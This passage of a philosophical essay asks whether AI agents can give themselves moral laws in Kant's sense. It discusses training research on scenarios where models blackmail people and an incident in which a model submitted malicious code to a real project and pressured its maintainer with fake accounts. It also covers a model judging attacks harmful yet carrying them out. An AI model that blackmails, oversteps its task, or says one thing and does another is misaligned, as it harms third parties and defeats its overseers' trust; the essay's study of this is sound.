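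Chai and Railton also want AI agents to control themselves according to ethical principles. At present people set most of these agents' final goals, but Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this. They compare training AI agents to raising children, who at three or four begin to resist adults' requests that they consider harmful or unfair. A machine that simply did what its user wanted would be dangerous if the user were malicious, so AI agents need some independent judgement.

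They then argue that AI agents would care about ethical principles because almost any agent needs security, resources and some freedom from interference, whatever its goals. AI agents would therefore benefit from rules against coercion and deception, just as people do. They would also have reason to prevent one superintelligent system from dominating everyone else, because it would threaten their goals too.

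Mutual benefit may be a good basis for cooperation, but it makes the rules hypothetical in Kant's sense. Each agent would have reason to follow them because they served its goals. A system about to dominate the others might have no such reason, since it could get what it wanted without their cooperation. Railton had argued that practical reasoning cannot be entirely hypothetical. Mutual benefit does not supply the unconditional principle that self-legislation needs.

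### Training on principles

Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Unlike a list of goals, it contains many principles that are meant to apply whatever task Claude is doing. Other people wrote it, but that does not by itself rule out self-legislation. Kant's moral law is the same for every rational being, so a person can give herself a law that she first heard from her parents. She does this if she accepts the law on her own authority, rather than only because they would punish her for breaking it.

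In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching such principles to older Claude models, using fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training one model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

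They got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour than models trained on scenarios resembling the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail, a separate measure, from 65% to 19%.

These results suggest that learning reasons can affect what a model does in situations unlike those in its training. This is some evidence that the model has acquired something more general than a habit of refusing blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A principle that a rational agent gives itself should not depend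 on what others call the agent. However, the model may have treated the scenario as a story about a different character, which it could write without abandoning its own principles, as a novelist can when writing about a blackmailer.

Later evidence about such training is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model is honest in conversations but not when using software tools, the simplest explanation is that it has learned how to behave in conversations. But people are inconsistent in similar ways. If a man is scrupulous with his friends but cheats on his taxes, we usually conclude that he is failing to live up to his principles, not that he is incapable of having any.

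A more striking failure occurred in the summer of 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given internet access to the model, which was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

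In October, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the incident. The institute's analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a replay of the scenario. In the replay, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it separately about attacking, it often answered that this would be harmful.

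The model may accept a principle against harming people and have broken it. A person can know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and Korsgaard insists that it must be possible to violate a principle one is under. But the replay is also compatible with the model's having learned to give good answers to ethical questions without using them when it acts. Because the researchers asked their question separately, we do not know whether the judgement that attacking was harmful played any part in the decision to attack.

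Further experiments could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could raise the ethical question in the middle of the task and see whether the model stopped. They could also see whether it admitted the mistake afterwards and avoided similar ones in new situations. Fleig-Goldstein follows Bilgrami in treating such responses to failure as a mark of commitment. He also proposes a test that does not require identifying beliefs inside the system. He argues that when a committed agent's limitations change, it can change how it thinks so that it keeps doing as well as its resources allow. For example, a person committed to keeping her promises might start writing them down when her memory gets worse.

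Passing this test would be good evidence that a system was reliably pursuing an aim. But a heteronomous agent could also pass it. Kant's man who keeps his promises only for fear of losing his credit would buy a diary too if he became forgetful, and his strategy adapts just as well as hers. Kant thought that experience could never establish with certainty that even a human being had acted purely from duty, so it would be unreasonable to demand such proof from a machine. We can reasonably ask whether a machine keeps to a principle when doing so frustrates every goal it has chosen, and whether it can reject a principle in its training for reasons it applies consistently elsewhere. Either would be better evidence that it had given itself a law than its ability to choose goals, though neither would be proof.
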